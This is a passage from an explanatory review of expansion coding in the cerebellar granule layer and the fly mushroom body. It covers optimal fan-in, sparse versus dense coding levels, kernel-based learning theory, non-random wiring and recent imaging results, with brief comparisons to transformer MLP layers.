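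Synapses also take up space and use energy, so Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017), whose paper supplied the formula for dimension, fixed the total number of input synapses, S = MK, where M is the number of cells and K is the number of inputs to each. A circuit can then add cells only by giving each one fewer inputs. The 1/M term in the formula becomes K/S, so it grows with K.

A simplified calculation, separate from the one in their paper, shows where the balance lies. It assumes 7,000 independent mossy fibres with normally distributed activity, equal weights, inhibition that subtracts the average, and on-off granule cells that are active 10% of the time. The total number of synapses is fixed at 836,000, or four for each of the rat's 209,000 granule cells.

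| Fan-in (K) | Number of cells (S/K) | Dimension, as a multiple of N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 836,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 418,000 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 279,000 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 209,000 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 167,000 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 119,000 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 84,000 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 52,000 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 8,400 | 1.0 |

The peak is broad, with anything from three to ten inputs coming within 10% of the maximum. The fuller calculation by Litwin-Kumar and colleagues gives a best value of four for the cerebellum and four to eight for the fly. Because the peak is so broad, the exact match at four is less impressive than it sounds, but the theory does explain why a granule cell doesn't have one input or a hundred.

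It also shows that low fan-in saves synapses. With four inputs per cell, the dimension is about 4.9N, roughly three quarters of the 6.6N that 209,000 cells would reach with random weights on all 7,000 fibres. But connecting every cell to every fibre would take nearly 1.5 billion synapses, 1,750 times as many.

Developing flies seem to keep the number of inputs per Kenyon cell steady even when the number of Kenyon cells changes. Elkahlah and colleagues altered the number of Kenyon cells to see whether these cells or the projection neurons that connect to them would adjust. When they killed some of the stem cells that produce Kenyon cells, the surviving Kenyon cells grew their usual number of claws and the projection neurons made fewer terminals. One projection neuron that normally makes about ten terminals made about five. When they instead made the stem cells multiply, the number of Kenyon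 cells more than doubled in some flies, and in the largest of these mushroom bodies the number of terminals doubled too.

As a fly develops, each type of Kenyon cell grows a built-in number of claws however many cells there are, so the total number of synapses rises and falls with the number of cells. Evolution could still have set the number of claws under a limit on total synapses, but these experiments can't show whether it did. The locust is harder for the theory to explain, since its Kenyon cells take input from about half of all projection neurons.

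### Fan-in and the speed of learning

Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver, in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a wiring budget. They modelled a ball of granule layer 80 micrometres across, with about 180 mossy-fibre terminals and 480 granule cells. Each cell connected at random to terminals about 15 micrometres away, the usual length of its dendrites. Each cell's threshold was three quarters of the largest possible input.

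A perceptron, an error-correcting readout, then learned to sort patterns of activity into randomly assigned classes. It received the granule cells' activity in one condition and the mossy fibres' activity directly in the other. Learning speed was how quickly its error fell to a set level, and the ratio of the two speeds shows how much the granule layer helps.

Nearby mossy fibres probably carry related signals, so the researchers also ran a version of the model in which nearby terminals tended to be active together. The granule layer then made learning up to eight times faster. The best results came with two to five inputs per cell and many active fibres. With 16 inputs per cell, the readout learned more slowly from the granule cells than from the raw mossy-fibre signals.

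The difference could have come from sparser activity, a larger spread of activity patterns or lower correlations. To isolate the effect of correlations, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues shuffled the granule cells' activity until it was exactly as correlated as the mossy fibres' activity. The shuffling preserved each cell's firing rate and variance, as well as the overall sparseness. With shuffled activity, learning was fast at every fan-in they tried. Compared with this baseline, the real correlations made learning up to 20 times slower in densely wired networks and up to four times faster in sparsely wired ones.

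The speed-up was possible because the granule layer can remove correlations in its input. If two cells have few inputs in common, much of the correlated input stays below their thresholds and never reaches their outputs. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the thresholds. It also disappeared at high fan-in, because the wiring itself made the summed inputs too similar.

Sparse activity does little to explain why four inputs are enough. On average, networks with four and with 16 inputs per cell made the activity sparser by similar amounts. As the mossy fibres became more correlated, the gain in sparseness shrank while the gain in learning speed grew. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues conclude that expansion and decorrelation matter more for pattern separation than sparse activity, which Marr and Albus had emphasised.

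A more detailed model with spiking neurons, realistic synapses and noisy inputs gave the same pattern of results, although the largest speed-up was about fourfold. Evidence from animals is indirect. Deleting a chloride transporter in granule cells lowers their firing threshold, and mice with this change are worse at consolidating what they have learned. The model would predict this, but the experiment did not alter the fan-in.

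The result at 16 inputs depends on the small size of the ball. Two cells that each draw 16 inputs from 180 terminals share 1.4 of them on average, but would share only 0.04 if they drew from 7,000 fibres. The penalty for high fan-in is therefore much larger among neighbours than among all the cells that a Purkinje cell receives input from. The small pool is realistic for neighbouring cells because a granule cell can only reach nearby terminals.

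### Keeping the information

An expansion layer can also fail by losing information. In *Network structure within the cerebellar input layer enables lossless sparse encoding*, Billings and colleagues asked how many inputs a granule cell should have for the layer to make activity sparser while keeping different input patterns distinct.

Their basic model has 176 mossy-fibre terminals and 509 granule cells, each either on or off. The researchers used one billion random input patterns, roughly the number of 30-millisecond intervals in a small rodent's one-year life. Distinguishing a billion equally likely patterns takes log₂(10⁹), or 29.9 bits. They count an encoding as lossless if the granule cells' activity retains more than 99% of these bits.

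With one input per cell, the layer kept the information over a wide range of input activity but did not make the activity sparser. As the number of inputs per cell increased, with the threshold set at about three quarters of them, the activity became sparser, but the layer lost information over more of the range.

A binomial calculation shows why. Suppose that 30% of the mossy fibres are active. A granule cell with three inputs that needs all three fires with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so about 14 of the 509 cells are active. A cell with 20 inputs that needs 15 fires with probability of about 0.00004. For about 98% of input patterns, no cell in the layer fires, so the readout cannot distinguish those patterns. If 80% of the fibres are active, the 20-input cell fires about 80% of the time. The layer then transmits the information, but its code is no sparser than the input.

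With many inputs per cell, the layer therefore behaves like a switch that is nearly always off or nearly always on. With few inputs, it responds more gradually, which suits the cerebellum because recordings show that mossy fibre activity varies widely. Billings and colleagues also let the threshold rise with the total input, as it would under the influence of Golgi cells. The best networks combined this kind of threshold with few inputs per cell, and more realistic spiking models confirmed this.

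A lossless code can still hold information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. In the exclusive-or example, the readout had both inputs from the start, but no weighted sum of them could give the answer. The result of Billings and colleagues therefore supplements the arguments about dimension and learning speed but could not replace them.

### When the input weights learn

All of these results assume that the connections from mossy fibres to granule cells are random and that only the readout learns. When Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also trained the input weights with an error signal, dense wiring worked better than sparse wiring, and training the input weights helped only if each cell had more than about ten inputs.

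A simple case suggests why. Suppose a task depends on one direction in the space of 7,000 inputs, and every input contributes equally to that direction. The cosine between a cell's weights and this direction is 1 if they align perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. With random weights, the typical cosine is 1/√7,000, or about 0.012, whether the cell has four inputs or 7,000, so the extra synapses don't improve the alignment.

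Learning, however, lets a cell with K inputs adjust its weights until the cosine is √(K/7,000). That is 0.024 for a cell with four inputs, hardly better than chance, and 1 for a cell with all 7,000. An error signal can do little to improve a granule cell's cosine, because the cell receives no input from 6,996 of the 7,000 fibres, however strong its four synapses are.

Gradient descent trains every input weight of a transformer's MLP layer on the language model's errors, which is the condition under which dense wiring works better. The cerebellum's optimum of four inputs therefore gives no reason to think that MLP units have too many inputs. Some researchers train transformers with most weights set to zero, but mainly to make the models easier to interpret.

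The wiring budget also works differently in an MLP layer. S = MK counts only input synapses, so with S fixed, cutting the inputs per cell from 7,000 to four allows 1,750 times as many cells. Each unit in Qwen3.5-27B's gated MLP layers has two sets of 5,120 input weights and another 5,120 output weights. Cutting each set of input weights to four would leave the output weights unchanged, so the same number of parameters would allow only about three times as many units.

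Xie and colleagues note that engineers can often remove many of a trained artificial network's connections with little loss of performance. In the paper's models, sparsely connected layers behave much like dense ones under a certain condition, and the researchers suggest that this condition may help explain when such pruning works.

### What the input cells carry

The condition concerns the signals on the mossy fibres. A movement may depend on only a few variables, such as the angles and speeds of two joints, even if thousands of fibres carry them. Xie and colleagues therefore describe the input in two stages. A matrix A maps D task variables to the activity of N input cells, and the input weights J then combine this activity in the expansion layer. Each granule cell's row of the product JA gives its sensitivity to the task variables.

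Four inputs per granule cell are enough if each input cell responds to its own random mixture of the task variables. In simulations with three task variables, 7,000 input cells and 200,000 granule cells, networks with four inputs per granule cell learned about as well as fully connected ones. This held for functions that change slowly with the input and for those that change quickly. The sum of four random mixtures is another random mixture, so the granule cells' preferred combinations of variables still cover the space almost evenly.

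The result changes if each input cell carries only one variable. With three variables and four equal inputs, a granule cell's tuning depends only on how many of its inputs carry each variable. For example, it might have two inputs for the first variable and one for each of the others, or four for the first and none for the rest. Only 15 such divisions exist, so the circuit contains at most 15 kinds of granule cell, however many fibres and granule cells it has. In the simulations by Xie and colleagues, low fan-in reduced performance dramatically in this case.

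In their analysis, tasks with few variables need a fan-in larger than the number of variables and much smaller than the number of input cells. For tasks with about as many variables as input cells, such as telling random patterns apart, a fan-in far below the number of variables is enough. When they fixed the total number of synapses at 10,000 and varied the fan-in, a small fan-in was best for every smooth function they tried.

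It therefore matters whether mossy fibres carry mixed signals. Xie and colleagues point out that the motor cortex, a major source of the cerebellum's input, spreads movement variables over many neurons. The review *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* describes a tracing study in mice that found sensory and motor fibres converging on the same granule cells. This is evidence that signals mix in the granule cells, but not that each fibre carries mixed signals. In forelimb regions, however, the inputs to a single granule cell can carry closely related information, which is some evidence against mixing.

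Language models seem to represent features as directions that usually involve many coordinates of the residual stream. If so, the input to an MLP layer is mixed, and a random layer with few inputs per unit might do nearly as well as a random dense one. This inference from the cerebellar model does not apply to layers trained to read particular mixtures.

### Is the wiring random?

The birthday calculation assumes that each granule cell can connect to any of 7,000 fibres, but a real cell's dendrites reach only about 20 micrometres. At the density that Billings and colleagues measured in the rat, a ball of that radius contains about 22 mossy-fibre terminals and 64 granule cells. There are 7,315 ways to choose four terminals out of 22, so exact duplicates should still be rare. Partial overlap would be much more common, because two cells in the same place would share 0.7 inputs on average, compared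 with 0.002 if they drew from all 7,000 fibres.

*Morphological Constraints on Cerebellar Granule Cell Combinatorial Diversity* (Gilmer and Person, 2017) studied this limit in a spatially realistic model. As the variety of mossy fibres increased, the variety of combinations in the granule cells soon stopped growing, partly because the dendrites are so short. Longer dendrites would give more variety but presumably take up more space in the most densely packed layer of the brain.

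A granule cell's four inputs may not carry four different signals. Each mossy fibre forms many terminals, and researchers disagree about whether one granule cell can contact two of them. Billings and colleagues consider it unlikely, because a fibre's terminals are typically 20 to 60 micrometres apart and dendrites are rarely longer than 30. Houston, Diamanti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the significance of morphological diversity for cerebellar granule cell excitability*, measured the shapes of both terminals and dendrites and found that this could happen. If two of a cell's four inputs come from the same fibre, the cell has an effective fan-in of three, with extra weight on one input.

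In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues used electron microscopy to trace the connections in part of a mouse cerebellum. According to the summary by Han and colleagues in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, granule cells share inputs more often than they would in a random model with the same anatomy, and some terminals connect to many more granule cells than others. Both departures from randomness should lower the dimension. But Xie and colleagues report that the dimension predicted from the reconstructed wiring differs only modestly from that of a random network.

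Han and colleagues combined electron and light microscopy in adult mice to divide mossy-fibre terminals into two molecular classes. An editorial, *Cerebellar computations across the lifespan*, reports that individual granule cells prefer particular classes, but also describes the pattern as bringing molecularly distinct inputs to each cell. A preference for one class would make a cell's inputs more alike than chance would, while a tendency to combine classes would make them more varied. Either way, the connections are not purely random.

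The fly's mushroom body shows the same two kinds of structure. Some input channels connect to more Kenyon cells than others, and certain channels form groups, so a Kenyon cell that receives input from one channel in a group is likely to receive input from others in that group. This pattern develops without neural activity, which suggests it is genetic. Dorrell and Latham ask what the fly might gain from it.

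Their approach starts from the kernel, the similarity between the expansion layer's responses to two inputs:

k(x, x′) = φ(Jx) · φ(Jx′)

Suppose that the readout has learned a single example, x₁, with the label z₁. The smallest weights that produce the right answer are proportional to the layer's response to x₁. For a new input x, the readout then gives

z₁ × k(x₁, x) / k(x₁, x₁)

so it generalises to new inputs in proportion to their similarity to the old one. With more examples, one can split the function to be learned into independent components, each with an eigenvalue λ that depends on the kernel. The share of a component that the readout learns is

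λ / (λ + κ)

where κ gets smaller as the number of examples grows. The wiring J determines the kernel, and the kernel determines which components have large eigenvalues and need few examples.

Fully random wiring favours smooth functions and otherwise treats all inputs alike. Giving one input stronger connections than the rest is equivalent to stretching the input space along that axis, which makes functions that vary with this input easier to learn. If two inputs form a group whose weights have correlation ρ, the space stretches by a factor of √(1 + ρ) along their sum and shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ) along their difference. When ρ = 0.5, these factors are 1.22 and 0.71. The network then learns more easily to respond to the group as a whole, but less easily to distinguish between input patterns that activate different members.

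Dorrell and Latham found the same broad tendencies in simulations with sparse connections in which only the top 10% of cells were active. But their examples have only three inputs, and it is still a guess that the favoured functions are ones a fly needs. Still, the account shows why we can't tell from dimension alone whether a departure from randomness is harmful. Structured wiring may lower the dimension but speed up learning on the tasks that matter to the animal.

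Experience also changes the input synapses. According to Rudelt and colleagues, a synapse from a mossy fibre to a granule cell strengthens when the cell's calcium level is high, weakens when it is intermediate and stays the same when it is low. In the fruit fly, long-term memory of a rewarded odour increases the number of input sites in the mushroom body that respond to that odour. Dopamine strengthens the Kenyon cells' responses if it arrives with the odour, but not if it arrives alone.

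Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that dense wiring performs better than sparse wiring when an error signal trains the input weights. The calcium rule uses only local activity, and dopamine marks an odour as important without specifying how each synapse should change to correct an error, so neither is equivalent to gradient descent. Climbing fibres do seem to carry errors, and they may influence plasticity in the granule layer directly or indirectly, but how much is unclear. If they turned out to guide the input synapses in detail, the theory would predict many more than four inputs per granule cell.

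## How sparse should the activity be, and how sparse is it in real brains?

Depending on its threshold, a granule cell with four inputs could fire when any one of them is active or only when all four are. The thresholds across the layer therefore set the coding level, which is the fraction of cells active at once. Marr and Albus expected it to be low, with only a few granule cells active in any one situation. Later theory supports them for tasks that require learning arbitrary associations. But recordings from awake animals show much denser activity, which raises the question of what tasks a sparse code is good for.

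### Telling stimuli apart and recognising them again

An animal that has learned to avoid a smell must tell it from other smells (discrimination) and still recognise it when it varies slightly (generalisation). In 2013 Barak, Rigotti and Fusi found that the coding level of neurons with mixed selectivity controls the trade-off between the two. Sparser responses overlap less, which helps discrimination, but they also change more when the stimulus changes slightly, which harms generalisation.

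In the sparsest possible code, each stimulus activates a single cell. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the fly's smell circuit, points out that 2,000 Kenyon cells could then represent only 2,000 odours. If the one cell for an odour failed to respond, the fly would miss the odour.

Less extreme codes are also sensitive to noise. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, studied stimuli that come in clusters. Mao and Ryali explain the model in a set of course slides, *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*. Each cluster has a random binary string at its centre, and its other members are copies with some digits flipped. Random weights carry these patterns to a larger layer, where only the most strongly driven cells are active. Mao and Ryali also explain that this expansion amplifies noise more when the code is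 sparser, because the cells that switch on or off between two versions of a stimulus make up a larger share of the active cells when few are active.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that the inputs are normally distributed and that a noisy version of a pattern has a correlation of 0.8 with the original. When the coding level is 50%, about 80% of the cells that responded to the original respond again. This falls to 56% at a coding level of 10%, and to 38% at 1%. Cells that exceed a high threshold usually do so by a small margin, so a slight change in the input silences many of them.

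The signal-to-noise ratio of a Hebbian readout is dim (1 − Δ)²/P, where dim is the dimension of the code, Δ is the noise passed on to the expansion layer, and P is the number of associations. A sparser code raises the dimension, which increases the ratio, but it also raises Δ, which reduces it. The table applies this formula to a simplified case that does not come from any of these papers, with N independent inputs, 30N on-off cells with random weights, the same correlation of 0.8, and as many associations as inputs (P = N).

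| Coding level | Dimension, as a multiple of N | Response kept (1 − Δ) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 0.59 | 19% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 0.51 | 9% |
| 5% | 12 | 0.47 | 5% |
| 2% | 21 | 0.41 | 3% |
| 1% | 26 | 0.37 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.26 | 8% |

Below 1%, the dimension has almost reached its limit, the number of cells, while the noise continues to rise. The best coding level is therefore low, but well above zero. It also depends on how noisy the inputs are. If the correlation between the two versions falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the best level rises from 1–2% to 3–4%.

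Other models give somewhat higher values. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations to Enhance Memory Encoding*, which models granule cells in the hippocampus rather than the cerebellum, finds an initial optimum of 10 to 15% and describes this as similar to the results of Barak and colleagues and of Babadi and Sompolinsky. When the model replaces some cells every day, as the hippocampus does, the optimum falls to 4 or 5% and errors become rarer.

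Very sparse codes become usable when the input weights are matched to the clusters of inputs. In Babadi and Sompolinsky's method, as Mao and Ryali describe it, each cluster centre is assigned a random, sparse set of cells, and Hebbian learning strengthens the connections from the centre's active inputs to those cells. Inputs from the same cluster then tend to activate the same cells, and the sets for different clusters hardly overlap because they are so sparse.

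As the number of clusters grows, the method's overlaps become as bad as those from random weights. The learning rule also requires the centre of every cluster, which Mao and Ryali consider in some sense more detailed information than the labels the readout is supposed to learn. The result therefore shows how much good input weights could help, but not that an animal could find them.

### The fly's odour code

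Kenyon cell activity in the fruit fly is about as sparse as the classic theory predicts. Mao and Ryali put the share of neurons that respond to an odour at 59% in the earlier, dense stage of the fly's smell pathway and 6% in the later, sparse stage. According to *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, experiments generally find that 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to any given odour.

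The same paper offers another reason why the code is not sparser. The wiring to the Kenyon cells differs from fly to fly, yet some responses later in the circuit are similar across individuals. In the paper's simulations, making the Kenyon cells' activity sparser reduced this similarity. This reason applies only if flies benefit from responding alike, whereas the trade-off between discrimination and generalisation affects each fly separately.

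The classic theory suits odours well. Whether a smell predicts food or danger is largely arbitrary, so a fly often has to give opposite labels to unrelated patterns. Many cerebellar tasks are not like this.

### Dense activity in granule cells

Granule cells are tiny and tightly packed, so for decades it was hard to measure how many were active at once. Two-photon calcium imaging made this easier. Researchers make the cells produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters, which happens when a cell fires. They then use a microscope to record many cells at once through a window in the skull.

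Wagner, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Cerebellar granule cells encode the expectation of reward*, imaged granule cells while mice moved a forelimb to obtain a reward. They show 188 cells from one example mouse, recorded over three sessions. Besides signals about the movement, they found activity that reflected whether the mouse expected a reward, which classical accounts of the cerebellum had not predicted.

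In *Cerebellar granule cells acquire a widespread predictive feedback signal during motor learning*, published the same year, Giovannucci, Badura and colleagues followed granule cells over several days of eyeblink conditioning. In this task, a neutral stimulus such as a light precedes a puff of air to the eye, and the mouse learns to close its eye before the puff arrives. At first the granule cells responded to the neutral stimuli and the puff. By the end, two thirds of the monitored cells had acquired a response that matched or preceded the learned eyelid movement. The cells' activity also varied together from trial to trial, so much of it was redundant.

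Also in 2017, Knogler and colleagues reported dense granule-cell activity in larval zebrafish. Badura, quoted by PsyPost, explains that earlier work had missed such activity because researchers measured electrical signals, often in anaesthetised animals, and could not see so many cells active at once.

Filio, Otchere and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards*, tested whether the apparent reward signal could be a movement signal, since a mouse that expects water also prepares to lick. They trained mice to push for a reward of dopamine delivered directly into the brain, which requires no drinking. Many granule cells were still active throughout the wait and stopped when the dopamine arrived. Their activity stretched to fit the delay, whether it was one second or two.

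These recordings rule out a layer that is nearly silent during behaviour, but they do not give a coding level that can be used directly in the formulas. The first difficulty is that a cell may respond for only part of a trial. If two thirds of the cells each respond for a tenth of the trial, at scattered moments, only about 7% are active at any instant. In the eyeblink experiment, however, the responses clustered around the same movement, so the code at that moment was surely much denser.

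Imaging can also overstate the fraction of active cells. Software usually identifies cells by their changing brightness, so it may not count cells that never fire. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues, for instance, analysed only granule cells with detectable activity on both of the days they compared. This was sensible for their purpose, since the microscope might have lost track of a missing cell, but it means their result can't be used to estimate how many cells are silent.

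Dense activity can also be high-dimensional, because half of the cells in a layer can be active at every moment but in a different combination each time. In 2021 Lanore and colleagues imaged the axons of granule cells while mice behaved spontaneously, and found high-dimensional activity.

A direct test of expansion coding has to compare granule cells with their inputs. *Cerebellar Expansion Recoding During a Mouse Forelimb Reaching Task*, a 2026 poster from University College London, describes simultaneous recordings of mossy fibres and parallel fibres in mice reaching for either one or three locations. Preliminary results suggest that activity is sparser and less correlated in the parallel fibres, as Marr and Albus proposed. The researchers could read the target of the reach from either population, and were still analysing whether the dimension of the activity increases from mossy to parallel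 fibres. So a granule code can be dense by the standards of the classic theory and still be sparser than its input.

### Why smooth tasks favour denser codes

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between flies and mice to the tasks that the circuits have to learn. They compared two families of tasks in model networks. In the first, the network learned to sort random patterns into two arbitrary categories and then had to classify noisy versions of them. The best coding level stayed below 10% regardless of the number of patterns, the amount of noise, or the number of variables describing the patterns.

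In the second family, the network learned a continuous function of three variables from only 30 examples, and then had to give the right output at new points. The functions were random, but each had a length scale, γ, which determines how far the input has to move before the output changes much. For two inputs a distance d apart, the outputs have a correlation of

exp(−d² / 2γ²)

The correlation between a function's values at two inputs is 0.61 when the inputs are one length scale, γ, apart and 0.14 when they are twice as far apart. Sparse codes worked best for functions with a short length scale, which change quickly. The best coding level was much higher for functions that change slowly. The difference was greatest when there were few examples to learn from.

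The explanation uses the kernel, which is the overlap between the layer's responses to two inputs. Lowering the coding level narrows the kernel, so each example affects only its close neighbours.

For random categories, only two parts of the kernel matter. Unrelated patterns should overlap little, and a pattern should overlap strongly with its noisy version. A narrow kernel works well if it is still wide enough to include the noisy version. For a smooth function, the whole shape of the kernel matters because new inputs can lie at any distance from the examples.

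To predict the error, Xie and colleagues split the kernel, K(x, x′), into independent components, called modes:

K(x, x′) = Σ λ_α ψ_α(x) ψ_α(x′)

Each ψ_α is a fixed pattern over the space of inputs, and its eigenvalue λ_α measures how strongly the layer represents that pattern. If the inputs lie evenly on a circle, the modes are sine and cosine waves that go through one, two, three or more cycles on the way round. On a sphere of any dimension, the corresponding patterns are the spherical harmonics. The target function is a sum of the same modes, each with a weight c_α. The expected squared error is then

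Error = C₁ Σ (c_α / (C₂ + λ_α))²

where C₁ and C₂ are the same for every mode.

The formula follows from how much of each mode the readout learns. If the learned share is λ/(λ + κ), as in Dorrell and Latham's analysis, the missing share is κ/(λ + κ), and the mode contributes (cκ/(λ + κ))² to the squared error. Summing over the modes gives the formula, with κ as C₂ and κ² as part of C₁. The rest of C₁ accounts for the random selection of examples the network sees. A mode adds little error if the target hardly contains it (small c) or if the layer represents it strongly (large λ).

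A simplified calculation, separate from the paper, shows the effect of the coding level. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle and each cell responds most strongly to a preferred direction, with its response falling to zero some distance away on either side. At a coding level of 10%, each cell responds to an arc of 36 degrees, and at 30% to an arc of 108 degrees. The table gives the share of the kernel contributed by waves with different numbers of cycles.

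| Cycles around the circle | Share at a 10% coding level | Share at a 30% coding level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 42% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 4 | 12% | 1% |

The denser code puts most of its strength into slow waves and almost none into the four-cycle wave. Given a handful of examples, it would learn a one-cycle function better than the sparse code would, but a four-cycle function worse. Xie and colleagues call this tendency to learn some functions better than others the network's inductive bias.

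Dimension alone does not determine how well a readout learns. In this example the sparse code has a dimension of about 16 and the dense code about 5, but the readout learns the slow function less well from the sparse code and learns only the other function better from it. The sparse code does worse on the slow function because it spreads its strength over many fast waves that the task does not need.

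### From toy functions to animal tasks

Xie and colleagues also modelled four tasks that cerebellum-like circuits perform. In one, the network had to predict how far a hand would move in the next 0.2 seconds from the arm's two joint angles, their speeds and the forces at the joints. The best coding level for this task was much higher than for random categories. In a model of the fly that sorted odours into attractive and aversive, the best level was below 10%, in line with the recordings from Kenyon cells.

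The third task came from weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric pulses and must cancel the signal their own pulse produces. Performance improved as the coding level rose, then plateaued at about the level estimated from measurements of real cells. This is the closest the theory comes to a numerical test, since the biology of this circuit is unusually well known.

The fourth task was the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which moves the eyes against the movement of the head to keep vision steady. A wide range of coding levels worked, including sparse ones, so under this theory not every movement task needs dense activity. The target function in this model had a sharp bend, and a sparse code can learn such a function efficiently.

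The main result also held when the readout learned gradually from an error signal like the one climbing fibres carry. Codes with coding levels of f and 1 − f generally performed alike, so a layer with 90% of its cells active could do about as well as one with 10%. Activity uses energy, which presumably explains why such dense codes are rare in recordings.

eLife published the referees' reports with Xie and colleagues' paper, and one, by the neuroscientist Henrik Jörntell, is critical. He points out that he and Spanne had argued for dense coding in 2013, using a similar model of a two-joint arm. He also notes that nobody has observed mossy-fibre activity in behaving mammals that resembles the random patterns of the categorisation task, whereas the arm model's inputs do resemble real recordings. On his view, the case for sparse coding in mammals was weak from the start.

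Jörntell's most serious objection is that mossy fibres carrying similar information end near one another, whereas in the model, granule cells sample their inputs at random. The published version of the paper argues that the wiring can be ordered on a large scale and still be disordered on a small one, and cites recordings in which neighbouring granule cells respond to several distinct inputs. This is a reasonable defence, but the amount of mixing has to be measured and can't be determined from the model. Another referee thought the model too abstract to say much about the cerebellum, because it includes little beyond a wide layer and a feedforward structure. That is a weakness in a theory of one brain region, though it makes the mathematics easier to apply elsewhere.

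### What happens when inhibition is reduced

If circuits adjust their coding level to their tasks, changing that level artificially should make them perform worse. Researchers have changed the level in flies and mice by interfering with the cells that keep activity sparse.

Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) disrupted the APL neuron's inhibition of Kenyon cells in flies. More Kenyon cells then responded to each odour, and the flies became worse at telling similar odours apart, as theory predicts when responses overlap too much.

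In 2022 Fleming, Field and colleagues blocked inhibition from Golgi cells to granule cells in mice. Granule-cell activity became denser, and the animals did worse at eyeblink conditioning. *Cerebellar microcircuits enable robust evidence-based decisions through cortico–cerebellar coupling* describes a computer model of decision-making in which sparser granule-cell activity made decisions more robust when the evidence overlapped.

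The mouse result seems to conflict with the recordings of Giovannucci and colleagues, who found widespread activity in the same task. But according to Xie and colleagues, Fleming and colleagues also found that granule cells responded sparsely to sensory stimuli after controlling for activity related to movement. This could explain the conflict, since the mouse may need a sparse code for the cue it has to recognise, while the movement that follows activates many cells.

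Both experiments made activity denser in tasks that require discrimination, so their results would also fit the older view that sparse activity is always better. Making activity *sparser* would distinguish the two theories, because only the newer one predicts that this should impair smooth motor control. Xie and colleagues propose this test but cite no experiment that has done it. The results would need careful interpretation, because stronger inhibition could also weaken or delay the signals to the Purkinje cells.

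### Rotating a code instead of expanding it

Garcia-Garcia and colleagues simultaneously imaged granule cells and the premotor cortical neurons that send them signals through a relay in the brainstem, recording about 175 granule cells and 143 cortical neurons per session. Nine mice learned to push a handle with one paw and to run on a ball through a virtual corridor. The tasks looked and felt very different but had the same timing, with a drop of water arriving one second after the action. The researchers followed many of the same cells from one task to the other.

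Within each task, cortical and granule cell activity had almost the same dimension. The eigenvalue formula, applied to activity averaged over trials, gave 4.2 for the cortex and 5.0 for the granule cells in the reaching task, and 4.3 and 3.9 in the running task. These values levelled off well below the number of cells recorded as more cells were included. About a quarter of the cells in each population peaked during the delay and half after the reward, so the granule layer was about as densely active as the cortex.

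Granule cell activity was much less similar across the two tasks than cortical activity was. The correlation between a cell's activity in one task and its activity in the other was 0.58 for cortical neurons and 0.23 for granule cells. When the researchers compared the main patterns of activity across each whole population, the figures were 0.83 for cortical neurons and 0.24 for granule cells.

These changes in the granule cells were coordinated. In each task the population's activity traced a loop, and between tasks the loop turned while largely keeping its shape. In the simplest case, activity moves around a circle in a plane with perpendicular axes u and v:

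x(t) = u cos t + v sin t

If the circle turns by an angle α within the plane, this becomes

x′(t) = u cos(t + α) + v sin(t + α)

Rotation by an angle α keeps the distance between any two moments the same, so similar inputs remain similar. But the correlation between the same moment in the two tasks becomes cos α, which is zero after a quarter turn. After a half turn, every cell that used to increase its activity decreases it. Single cells can therefore appear to change their timing arbitrarily while the population activity keeps its form.

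If the second task's loop is only turned within the plane, a Purkinje cell with fixed weights that produces y(t) in the first task has to produce y(t + α) in the second, the same output shifted in time. It can learn unrelated outputs for the two tasks only if the second loop extends into new dimensions. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues saw both turns within the plane and extensions into new dimensions, and both were larger in granule cells than in the cortex.

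The rotation affected how well a simple decoder worked across tasks. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish the delay from the period after the reward in one task, then tested it on the other. It was right 90% of the time with cortical activity but only 68% with granule-cell activity. When they tested it on another day of the same task, it was right 95% of the time with cortical activity and 87% with granule-cell activity. The separation between tasks was also strongest in mice that had learned to anticipate the reward in both, with a correlation of 0.6 between skill and separation. This correlation doesn't show that the separation caused the skill.

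To ask why such a code might be useful, the researchers simulated a circuit with four mossy-fibre inputs per granule cell, a hundredfold expansion and a readout that learned two prediction tasks in turn. They compared three versions of the granule layer:

- A relay that kept the shape of its input learned quickly but forgot the first task while learning the second.
- A sparse, high-dimensional expansion forgot little but learned very slowly.
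- A layer that rotated its input between tasks learned about as quickly as the relay and forgot about as little as the expansion.

The slow learning of the expansion fits the kernel theory, because predicting the next point on a smooth path is a task for which nearby inputs should have overlapping responses. The success of the rotation is weaker evidence, because the researchers built the rotation into the model instead of letting it arise from the circuit. The two simulated tasks also differed in how far ahead the network had to predict, and looking further ahead along a loop is much like a rotation, so the tasks may have suited that version of the layer. The researchers suggest that in the brain, a signal about the current task changes how strongly granule cells weigh their inputs, but this mechanism is still a proposal.

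Repetition and averaging also partly explain the low dimension. When a mouse repeats one movement, its neural activity, averaged over many trials, follows a single smooth path through the space of possible activity. Such a path spans few dimensions, regardless of how many the layer could use. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the total dimension could be high across the hundreds of situations an animal meets, even if each situation uses only a few dimensions. This would also reconcile their result with that of Lanore and colleagues, whose mice were free to behave in varied ways.

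### What survives of the classic theory

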